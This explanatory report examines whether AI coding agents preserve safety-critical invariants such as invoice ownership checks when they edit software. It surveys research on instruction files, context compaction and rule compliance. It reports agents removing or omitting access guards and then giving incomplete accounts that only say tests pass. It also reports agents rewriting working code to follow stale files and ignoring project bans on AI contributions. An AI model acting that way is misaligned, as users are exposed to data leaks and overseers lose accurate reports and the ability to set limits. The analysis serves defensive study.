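# Do AI Coding Agents Preserve Safety-Critical Invariants When Modifying Software?

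## What a safety-critical invariant is and how an agent's edit can break it

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the collection of files that makes up a piece of software), edits those files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. Developers use agents to build features, fix bugs and refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. Much of that software already contains safeguards that protect people. For example, a clinic's booking site shows each patient only their own appointments, and an infusion pump blocks any dose above its limit. An agent editing the software has to preserve these safeguards, even if the request doesn't mention them.

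An invariant is a property of a program that must hold before and after every change. One example is the rule that no customer may read another customer's invoice. A property that designers are free to change, such as the colour of the invoice page, is not an invariant. An invariant is safety-critical when violating it can harm people, expose data or let someone act without permission. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency and their Australian counterpart, cites a 2019 breach at a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The breach was possible because the software did not check whether the person requesting a record had any right to it.

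An invariant describes behaviour, and a guard is the code that enforces it, such as an ownership check, an input validation or an assertion that halts the program. A guard may be only a line or two long, and it may not be near the code it protects. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that guards in web applications can be in a comparison with the owner, in a database query that returns only the caller's rows, in a permission function deep inside a service, or in middleware (code that runs before the main handler) three files away. An agent that opens only the handler will not see a guard in the middleware.

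### The agent's loop

The model edits files only through a harness, the program around it that supplies its tools and instructions and runs the loop. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls the harness a software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI works. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and a description of the working environment, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's contents, or a message for the user. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

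On a coding task, the agent usually makes its tool calls in a similar order. It first searches the repository and opens the files that look relevant. Then it plans the change, and Codex has a tool for writing and updating this plan. Next it edits the files and runs the tests, which are small programs that exercise the software and compare the results with the expected ones. If any tests fail, it goes back to reading and editing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives much the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", with a test run at the start and another at the end.

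Finally, the agent sends a closing message and returns control to the user. Nothing in this process requires the message to be true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary Claude Code turn stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". The tests are often the only part of the process that can show that the model is wrong, so what they check matters a great deal.

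The edits then usually go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the main code. If a change breaks behaviour that used to work, programmers call this a regression.

### What a correct check has to do

Access to stored records is a good place to study invariants because it has an exact definition. An endpoint is a function that answers one kind of request from outside, such as "show me invoice 1041". Authentication establishes who sent the request, and authorization decides whether that person may do what they requested. A program can authenticate users correctly but omit authorization. MITRE's *CWE-862* gives the example of a bulletin board that verifies a user's name and password, then displays any private message the user requests without checking whom it was addressed to.

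Yang and colleagues define object-level authorization as a condition on every execution path of an endpoint, meaning every route the program can take through the code. Before any access to an object selected by the request takes effect, a check on the same path must establish that the caller has enough authority over that object. The check must apply to the authenticated caller and to the object the endpoint accesses, be strong enough for the operation, and end the request if it fails.

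Whether authority is "strong enough" depends on its level, from lowest to highest: none, read, write, full. Reading an object requires at least read authority, and changing, deleting or creating one requires at least write. A write "takes effect" at the statement that performs it, but a read takes effect only when the data leaves the endpoint. Code may therefore fetch an invoice, check who owns it, and then refuse to return it.

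Code can fail any of the four requirements and still contain something that looks like a check. Yang and colleagues searched 57 popular open-source applications and confirmed 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of them. They confirmed each flaw with a working attack that used two accounts with the lowest privilege the endpoint allows. The right-hand column gives their counts, and the invoice versions are illustrations.

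| Requirement | How an invoice endpoint can fail it | Flaws, of 112 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A check exists | Any logged-in customer gets any invoice | 40 |
| It acts for the authenticated caller | The code compares the owner with a user number taken from the request, so the attacker types in the owner's number | 12 |
| It concerns the object accessed | The code confirms that the caller owns their own account, then returns whichever invoice the request names | 41 |
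| It ends the request when it fails | The code logs a warning and returns the invoice anyway | 9 |
| It is strong enough | Permission to view an invoice is enough to delete it | 5 |

Of the remaining five, four involved identifiers that no check covered, and one let the request set an ownership field. Because the invariant must hold "on every path", code can also break it by providing a way around a correct check. For example, the condition "the caller is the owner, or the request contains the word force" correctly compares the caller with the owner but protects nothing, since the attacker controls the request.

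The 41 checks on the wrong object are the most instructive for anyone who edits code, human or agent, because they can look convincing. One was in a business-intelligence platform, in the endpoint that revokes a personal access token (a credential that lets scripts use the platform). The code used a permission library to check whether the caller could delete a token matching a certain description, and stopped the request if not. But it built that description from the caller's own user number and organisation, plus the token identifier in the request, without reading anything from the stored token. The check in effect tested whether callers may delete their own tokens, so every caller passed. The next line deleted the token by identifier alone, so any user who learned the identifier of another user's token could delete it, even if it belonged to a different organisation. An agent that copied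 this pattern into a new endpoint would copy the vulnerability too.

Two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, cover most of these flaws. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, means the software does not check authorization when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action. It ranks fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier. CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key, means one user can reach another's record by changing the value that identifies it. Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, describes a common case in which a customer whose invoice is at an address ending in 1041 changes the number to 1042 and sees a colleague's invoice. Security researchers also call such flaws IDOR (insecure direct object reference) or BOLA (broken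 object-level authorization), and use the terms loosely.

The two entries are not clearly separated. MITRE files CWE-639 under "incorrect" authorization, which suggests a check that exists but is wrong, yet the code sample in MITRE's *CWE-639* is an invoice lookup with no ownership check. More importantly, both entries describe the current code and don't record whether it once had a guard.

### An invoice, an owner and a second customer

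Suppose a billing application has two endpoints that load an invoice. Customers use one. Accounting staff use the other, and they may see everything.

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        raise NotFound()
    if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:    # the guard
        raise NotFound()
    return as_json(invoice)

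@staff_only
def audit_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        raise NotFound()
    return as_json(invoice)
```

A developer asks an agent to remove the duplication. The agent finds the lines that the functions share and moves them into a helper:

```python
def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
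        raise NotFound()
    return invoice

@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return as_json(load_invoice(invoice_id))

@staff_only
def audit_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return as_json(load_invoice(invoice_id))
```

The result is shorter and reads well. The owner comparison was in only one of the two functions, so it was not part of the duplication, and it did not make it into the helper or stay behind in `show_invoice`. Every logged-in customer can now read every invoice. The agent runs the tests:

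```python
def test_owner_sees_invoice():
    log_in("alice")                            # alice owns 1041
    assert get("/invoices/1041").status == 200

def test_unknown_invoice():
    log_in("alice")
    assert get("/invoices/9999").status == 404

def test_staff_sees_invoice():
    log_in("auditor")
    assert get("/audit/invoices/1041").status == 200
```

All three pass, before the edit and after it. The agent reports that it has removed the duplication and that the tests pass, and both statements are true. One more test would have exposed the problem:

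```python
def test_other_customer_gets_nothing():
    log_in("bob")
    assert get("/invoices/1041").status == 404
```

The old code returns a 404 ("not found") to Bob, but the new code returns Alice's invoice, so the test fails.

This is a preservation failure, meaning that a guard that existed before the agent's change is missing, weaker or bypassed after it. Here the guard is missing. It would be weaker if the agent had replaced the comparison of customers with a comparison of companies, so that colleagues could read each other's invoices. It would be bypassed if the agent had added a cache that returned a stored copy of the invoice before the comparison ran. Yang and colleagues found misplaced guards in at least twelve of 69 endpoints with a publicly fixed access-control flaw. In those twelve, a check existed but was placed after the access, on another branch, or behind an alternative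 that the client could select.

Now suppose the request had been for a new feature, a button that downloads an invoice as a PDF. The agent writes a `download_invoice` endpoint and leaves `show_invoice` alone, but the new function does not check that the caller owns the invoice. Bob can again read Alice's invoice, so the invariant is broken even though the agent removed no existing check. This is an omission failure, in which the agent does not write a guard that new code needs.

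You often can't tell from finished code whether a check was removed or never written. In a plugin for the chat platform Mattermost, Yang and colleagues found that the endpoints for editing and deleting a comment check whether the caller owns it, but the endpoint for undeleting one does not. Only the project's history could show whether someone lost that check in a clean-up or nobody wrote it. A count of vulnerabilities in finished software is therefore weak evidence of how often agents remove protections.

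The two failures also require different evidence. A tester can find a preservation failure by sending Bob's request to the old and new versions and comparing the responses, even without having seen the rule in writing. The PDF endpoint has no old version, so the tester has to know that the rule applies to it. Experiments that ask agents to build features and then run both functional and security tests mostly measure omission, so a poor result does not show that the same agents delete guards when they refactor.

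### Why passing tests is weak evidence

The invoice rule requires that, for every customer *u* and invoice *i*, the endpoint shows *i* to *u* only if *u* owns *i*. With 100 customers and one invoice each, there are 10,000 pairs, and the rule can be broken only in the 9,900 where the customer does not own the invoice. The customer tests above try one pair where the customer does own the invoice, plus an invoice that does not exist. The rule holds for those requests no matter what the code does, so more tests of customers reading their own invoices would not help check it.

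People usually write tests this way. They check that a feature does what it is meant to do, which here is to show the owner the invoice. Nobody's description of the feature includes refusing Bob. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research and supporting records, concludes more generally that passing tests does not by itself establish that two versions of a program behave alike. Regression tests can reject a change that damages existing behaviour, but only if some test exercises that behaviour.

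Test coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute, can rise even when an edit removes a protection. The tests never ran the line in the original `show_invoice` that denies Bob access, so a coverage tool would have marked it as untested. The agent's version omits that line, which raises coverage to 100 percent.

*Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, from an archived guide by the web-security foundation OWASP, recommends a long-standing remedy, which is to set up at least two users who own different objects and try to reach one user's objects from the other's account. One such test protects the invoice page against the edit above, but it covers only one pair of users, one operation and one path. A separate endpoint that deletes invoices needs its own test. Leaving such endpoints untested would be a substantial gap, because 41.7 percent of the 84 confirmed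 cases that Kaur classified from public bug-bounty reports let an attacker change, delete or trigger something that belonged to another user. The fourth requirement needs a different kind of test, in which a user who is allowed to view an invoice tries to delete it.

The existing test suite is even weaker against omission failures. No existing test covers the new PDF endpoint, and its first tests probably come from the agent that wrote it. Liang and colleagues warn that a model can generate tests with wrong expected answers, and that several generated solutions can agree because they share a misconception. An agent that assumed that any logged-in customer may download any invoice could write a test that logs in as Bob, requests Alice's invoice and expects to receive it.

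## How an agent learns that a rule exists

The developer who asked an agent to remove duplication from the billing application did not mention who may see an invoice. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can process at once). The harness loads instruction files and notes from earlier sessions into it, and the agent has to find everything else as it works.

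The team may have written the ownership rule in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This is a text file in the repository that contains the project's rules for agents, and the harness loads it automatically. The rule may instead be in a design document or security policy, which the agent has to find and open. If nobody wrote the rule down, the code and tests may still imply it, for example through the owner comparison in `show_invoice` or a test that logs in as Bob. Otherwise, the agent has only the model's general knowledge of how software should behave.

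Most projects have no instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their top folder, compared with 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. Counting other formats, such as the rule files for the Cursor editor, raises the overall figure to 29.1 percent.

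### How Claude Code and Codex CLI load the files

When a developer starts Claude Code in a folder, the harness loads the CLAUDE.md there and in every folder above it, the developer's personal file, and any file the organisation has installed on the machine. It joins them into one text, ordered from broadest to most specific. Codex CLI works similarly. Bolin describes a block of "user instructions" that Codex assembles from several sources, generally with the more specific ones later, and InfoQ (2026) lists AGENTS.md among the inputs.

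Both harnesses deliver this text as a user message, as they do the developer's request. In Codex, a message's role sets its weight, and user messages rank below developer messages, which rank below system messages. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code introduces the instructions with a preamble telling the model that it "MUST follow them exactly as written", while Codex adds only a heading with the project's path and a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. Despite the preamble, Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration and does not guarantee that the model will comply.

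Some rules load only when the agent works with certain files. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md once the agent reads or edits another file there, and a team can also attach rules to particular file paths. If the ownership rule is in `billing/CLAUDE.md` and the agent writes the PDF endpoint in `exports/` without opening anything in `billing/`, the rule never enters the context window. Claude Code can also truncate a long subfolder file. In a session with a 200,000-token window (tokens are the word fragments that models process), it passes on only the first 40,000 characters and adds a note that the model should read the rest.

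A project may have several files that disagree, and the outcome depends on which files they are.

| Situation | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Two CLAUDE.md files contradict each other | Claude Code loads both, and the model may follow either |
| A developer's personal rules contradict the project's | Claude Code loads both, and the model may follow either |
| The project has both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md | Claude Code reads only the CLAUDE.md, unless the developer changes a setting or the CLAUDE.md imports the other file |
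| A developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that has only an AGENTS.md | Claude Code stops reading the AGENTS.md for that developer, by default |
| Two AGENTS.md files contradict each other | The file closest to the edited code takes precedence |
| An AGENTS.md contradicts the developer's typed request | The request takes precedence |

The last two rows are conventions of the AGENTS.md format, which the Agentic AI Foundation maintains. When two lines conflict, these conventions determine which one an agent should follow, but the model still receives both. Xu and Wu found that both harnesses put the personal file and the project file into the same message.

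A careful team could easily miss the private-file case. Zarzycki found 2,566 repositories with only an AGENTS.md, about 43 percent of those with an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md. Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md files directly only since 18 September 2026. If a developer on one of these projects creates a CLAUDE.local.md to record a preferred test command, that developer's agent stops receiving the team's rules. Another 140 repositories have a CLAUDE.md that only points briefly to AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic, a pointer in ordinary words works only if the model opens the other file, whereas an import in Claude Code's own syntax loads it automatically.

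### What the files contain

Zarzycki found that a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md had a median combined length of 818 words. One project in ten had fewer than about 160 words, and one in ten had more than about 3,000. Language models split the texts into 341,852 statements and classified each as a rule, a description of the project, or a reference such as a command or link. In the average repository, 52.6 percent of statements were rules, 29.8 percent were descriptions, and the rest were references.

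The rules mostly concern everyday development. Around three quarters of repositories have at least one rule on code conventions, almost as many have one on building and delivering the software, and 60.2 percent have one on testing. Of the files with a rule on writing tests, only 4.9 percent prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests. This matters because a test is often the only place where a project records an invariant.

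Security is a less common subject. Zarzycki estimated that 28 percent of files contain security instructions, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 33 percent. The labelling model had found them in 41.8 percent, but Zarzycki lowered the figure because the model applied labels too freely to files that people had already labelled. An earlier study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, which labelled files by hand, found security instructions in 17 percent of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files. The two studies sampled different projects at different times, so the gap does not show that projects have been adding security rules. Both studies count a file if it has a single section on security, so the share of files that state who may read which record is presumably much smaller.

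Even a file that contains the right rule may not explain it. No reason is given for 74.0 percent of directives, and only 10.8 percent of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of them. A line such as "always load invoices through `find_for_user`" could be a style preference or the only check that stops Bob from opening Alice's invoice, and an agent can't tell which from the line alone. Zarzycki notes that whether reasons change what agents do is still an open question.

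The counts by subject are the least certain part of the census. Zarzycki labeled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. Excluding references, the hand labels matched the models' labels 82 to 83 percent of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43 to 50 percent of the time on its subject area.

### When the file and the code disagree

Instruction files can go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of AI configuration files had a single commit, meaning nobody changed them after adding them. By contrast, Zarzycki found later edits in 81.8 percent of instruction sets in popular open-source projects, but an edit to one line does not correct the others. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, an instruction file for agents in its repository still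 gave the version as 18 for 13 days.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do when the instruction file and the existing code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as printing messages or logging them. The existing code consistently used one convention and the file prescribed the other. Each convention was the code's in some projects and the file's in others, so a model's own preference could not explain the result. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each did every project twice with the plain setup and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

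Without the sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of choices and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex CLI pointed it out in 2 of 80. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the code from 17 of those 20 runs failed them.

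The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. When agents had this instruction, 91.4 percent of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the model receives the two sources. The outdated file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that an attacker can't take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page or file. The experiment fits this explanation, since adding one instruction reversed the outcome with the outdated file unchanged.

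These were coding conventions, not access rules, but the same behaviour could remove a guard. For example, an AGENTS.md might still contain the line "the gateway checks ownership, so do not repeat the check in handlers" after the team has retired the gateway. An agent that edits the code to match the file would delete the comparison in `show_invoice`.

In all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right, but the one-sentence remedy is risky when the reverse is true. If the file correctly requires an ownership check that the existing endpoints lack, an agent that favours the code will copy the flaw. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, which agents should follow, from descriptions, which agents can check against the code. "Customers see only their own invoices" reads like a description, but it is a rule, and code that contradicts it is defective. A team that adds the sentence would do well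 to exempt security requirements from it.

### Rules outside the instruction file

An agent that is not given a rule in writing may still infer it from the code. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) measured how well models do this. A program generated three codebases of 27 to 30 modules and planted 15 or 16 constraints in each. One kind barred a module from importing another directly, and another required data to pass through validation before it reached a certain module. Every constraint left evidence in a test, the documentation or the structure of the code.

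Each model had 20 actions for opening files, searching and inspecting functions. After every three actions, it had to report the architecture and constraints it had found. Sapunov scored the reports with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported constraints that are correct with the share of planted constraints that the model reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.778 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.739, while the weakest of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.125. These scores allow for small differences in format. Under exact matching, every model scored close to zero, largely because of how it wrote file paths and other fields.

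Links between modules matter too, because a guard is often in a different file from the code it protects. The best model found 69 percent of the links that appear as import statements, but no model found more than 18 percent of the 39 links in which one module calls another while the program runs.

Sapunov calls the results preliminary because they come from one run per codebase and one style of architecture. The prompt made the task easier than ordinary work by describing each type of constraint and giving worked examples, whereas a developer asking for a PDF button gives no hint that there is a rule to look for. The limit of 20 actions made the task harder, since a working agent can take far more. The models reported constraints but never edited the code, so the scores do not show whether an agent that has noticed a constraint will preserve it.

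An agent's general knowledge can make up for some missing rules, but not those that depend on a project's own decisions. In a login system example from *Good Tech, Messy Spec* (Veit, 2026), an incident report required access tokens to expire after five minutes. In a single run without that report, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, correctly added standard protection against reused tokens but set the expiry to 60 minutes. Veit ran too few tests to estimate a failure rate, and the model answered from a prompt instead of exploring a repository.

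### What a long session can erase

An agent can also learn a rule and then lose it. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing the older text with a summary or other shortened version. Bolin reports that Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Part of the replacement is encrypted, so a developer can't read that part to check whether it includes the rule.

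In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect on seven models. Each session began with a rule, continued with a long series of harmless tasks, and ended with a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when the full history was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 47 percent when they had never received the rule. The rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

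Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or a $100 spending limit, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break general norms even without a written rule, because their training already discourages it. In a separate check of the summaries, violations occurred in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept the rule and in 38 percent of the 315 where it did not.

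The agents in these tests sent emails, made purchases, ran database commands and read or disclosed data, but none of the tasks were coding tasks. Chen also made the summaries very short, and the violation rate fell to 7 percent when summaries could run to 300 words. The 30 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a coding agent forgets a rule. The difference between the two kinds of rule is more likely to carry over to coding. An agent may recognize without being told that customers shouldn't read each other's invoices, but it needs information in its context to learn that regional managers may see invoices only from their own region.

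Where a rule is stored greatly affects whether an agent keeps following it. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that compaction left intact, but an increase of 50 points when it was in an ordinary user instruction. After compaction, Claude Code rereads its main instruction file, the project's top-level CLAUDE.md, from disk and puts it back into the session. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders return only when the agent next opens a file there. A rule that the developer typed only into the chat is not reloaded this way, and Anthropic recommends moving it into CLAUDE.md.

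## Whether agents follow the rules they are given

An agent can have a rule in its context window and still break it. Researchers have measured how often this happens by comparing instruction files with the changes agents made in real projects, and by testing whether agents follow rules under controlled conditions.

### What agents' commits show

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files from public GitHub projects, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made in 268 of those projects. They matched each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time.

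Voria and colleagues then turned the instructions into programs that could check the commits. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and marked which ones were explicit, described a concrete action and left a trace in the files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts to judge whether a commit followed it. The model also wrote ten pairs of invented commits, one following the instruction and one breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60 percent of those. They ran each accepted script on the commits that touched the relevant kind of file.

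Most instructions dropped out along the way, and very few of the survivors concerned security:

| Stage | All instructions | Security instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit and concrete | 8,726 | 118 |
| Also visible in the files | 6,552 | 99 |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 | 48 |
| Has at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 18 |

On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4 percent of instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3 percent in none, and only 8.3 percent in some. This split is partly due to small samples, since the median instruction had three relevant commits and about a quarter had just one. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2 percent were followed either always or never. A team that finds agents following a few rules therefore learns little about whether they follow the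 others.

One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 27 did not faithfully implement their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which made the script too strict. Other scripts were too lenient because they reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues could not estimate the net effect of these errors. A script that is always too strict makes it look as if agents never follow its instruction, so faulty scripts probably account for some of the 37.3 percent. The scripts also received whole files rather than just the changed lines, so a violation that was there before the agent's edit could count against the agent.

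Mean compliance with the 18 security instructions was 58.6 percent and the median was 98.7 percent, so agents followed about half of them almost always and most of the others rarely. Eighteen instructions are too few to tell whether agents follow security rules more or less often than other rules. The sample is also unrepresentative, because fewer than half of the checkable security instructions yielded an accepted script. Rules such as "customers see only their own invoices" are probably scarce in it because they are hard to verify with a short script.

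Voria and colleagues found that agents followed instructions about implementation details 63.6 percent of the time, but instructions about testing, on which many invariants depend, 49.2 percent of the time. This was the only difference between subjects of instruction that held up when they excluded instructions with few commits.

### Rules that agents would follow anyway

Commits can't show whether an instruction had any effect. A team that tells an agent to indent Python code with four spaces will see near-perfect compliance, but it would see the same without the instruction. To distinguish rule-following from default behaviour, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks and scored them on 256 rules. They ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld and treated a behaviour as the default if at least five of the models shared it. For the remaining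 rules, they relied mainly on hand-assigned labels.

The models complied with 72.1 to 85.9 percent of all rules, but with 66.1 to 78.6 percent of rules that opposed their defaults. Every model did worse on these rules, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Among verdicts that came entirely from fixed programs, the average gap was 13.1 points, though those verdicts covered a different mix of rules.

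The exact scores are less reliable than the direction of the gap. A language model was used in 86.8 percent of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues replaced it with another model on a sample of 116, the two models agreed only 62.1 percent of the time.

These results fit Chen's finding that compaction affected organisation-specific rules much more than general safety norms. Protection beyond an instruction file is therefore most important for invariants that depend on a project's own decisions.

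### How the file is arranged

Advice on instruction files is often about form, such as keeping them short or putting important rules first. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal code audit. The comment does nothing when the program runs. Without the instruction, models never wrote it in 1,669 functions, so any `// @tracked` comment that appeared was a response to the file.

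The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one web application:

| What varied | Functions with the comment (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Rule's position in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| A contradicting rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |
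| Task: health-check endpoint, button, login system, dashboard or sidebar refactor | 82.6, 84.4, 72.7, 71.3, 45.1 |

None of the four features of the files had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and the contradicting rule. For position and the number of files, the experiment could rule out only differences larger than about six points.

The task affected compliance much more. Refactoring the sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, and it had by far the lowest compliance. The dashboard task involved a similar number of functions, but its compliance was 26.2 points higher. McMillan warns against concluding that agents follow rules less well when they modify code, because this was a single refactoring task that differed from the others in many ways. The result is still worth following up because preservation failures occur when agents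 modify existing code.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, a compliance rate of 75 percent would fall to about 63 percent after ten more functions. The actual decline was uneven and varied between tasks. McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data, so it needs independent confirmation. In the 9.7 percent of sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the instruction, 28 percent of functions still lacked the comment.

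McMillan's percentages show that a model can miss a rule that is short, unambiguous and easy to follow. They aren't an estimate of how often agents omit guards, because a missing ownership check is much more serious than a missing audit comment, and an agent can see from the code why the ownership check matters.

Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether it matters where in the prompt a rule appears. They gave nine older models pairs of contradictory rules through different channels and recorded which rule each model followed. System prompts, project files and the user's own messages tied for the highest precedence. Descriptions of tools and of skills (reusable packages of instructions) ranked lower. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models departed from this order, so the result is a tendency at best. It gives a team no reason to expect that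 moving a rule from AGENTS.md into the typed request would make a model more likely to follow it, at least in a fresh session.

### Several rules at once

Developers usually attach more than one condition to a request. They might ask an agent to fix a bug, but also to reproduce it first, leave the public interface alone and list the commands it ran. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) added such constraints to 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues, with about eight constraints per task. Some constraints were linked. They had to hold together, had to happen in a certain order, or competed, in which case the instructions stated which one took priority. An agent passed a competing pair if it upheld the higher-priority constraint, even if it broke the other.

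Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness performed best among 19 combinations of model and harness. It satisfied 70.1 percent of individual constraints and 63.7 percent of the links of all three kinds combined. It satisfied everything on the list in 19.0 percent of tasks.

That last figure makes agents look worse than they are when constraints compete. An agent that correctly sacrifices the less important constraint passes the priority item but fails the sacrificed constraint, and so fails the whole task. The measure also gives a missing line in the final report the same weight as a broken interface. The other scores are uncertain because a language model judged the items that simple rules could not decide, and it agreed least with human reviewers on ordering and priority.

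Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks without the constraints. In the main set of 14 combinations, adding the constraints changed agents' task completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. An evaluation that checks only whether the software works would therefore have missed nearly all the violations.

Agents complied most often with constraints on dependencies (72.4 percent), security and dangerous operations (68.7 percent) and the scope of changes (66.6 percent), and least often with those on reporting (41.0 percent) and workflow (50.1 percent). Constraints in the first three categories are often prohibitions, such as not editing files outside a certain folder, and a cautious agent can satisfy many of them without extra work. The security figure is based on only 49 constraints, most of them prohibitions, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent would write or keep an access check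 in the application it is editing.

### Rules that add a step and rules that stop the work

Open-source projects have begun to write rules for AI contributors, and some of these rules require an agent to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 106 issues in 49 repositories that have such rules. Some projects ban AI contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a critical step to a person. The researchers gave each issue to four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, and the open-source harness OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

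The researchers first ran the agents on each repository as it was. In a separate set of runs, they copied the relevant rule word for word into AGENTS.md. They also returned to those first runs that had broken a rule and sent the agent one message naming the rule and asking it to fix its submission. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule copied into AGENTS.md | Violations corrected after one message |
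| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Hand a step over to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The agents broke rules partly because they rarely looked for them. Excluding AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But ignorance does not explain the results for bans, because three of the four agents still never refused when the ban was copied into AGENTS.md, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. After a message that named the ban and asked for a correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

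These samples are small. Zero in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6 percent, and each agent had only nine or ten valid runs on handing over work. Within those limits, the difference between adding a step and abandoning the task is large and appears in all four agents.

Agents usually obey other kinds of prohibitions. In the Harness-IF tests, models broke 20.8 percent of rules that forbade or limited something and 23.8 percent of rules that required something. In ANCHOR, the categories with many prohibitions had some of the highest scores. A ban on contributing is different because obeying it means not doing what the user requested, whereas an agent told to stay out of a folder can still fix the bug.

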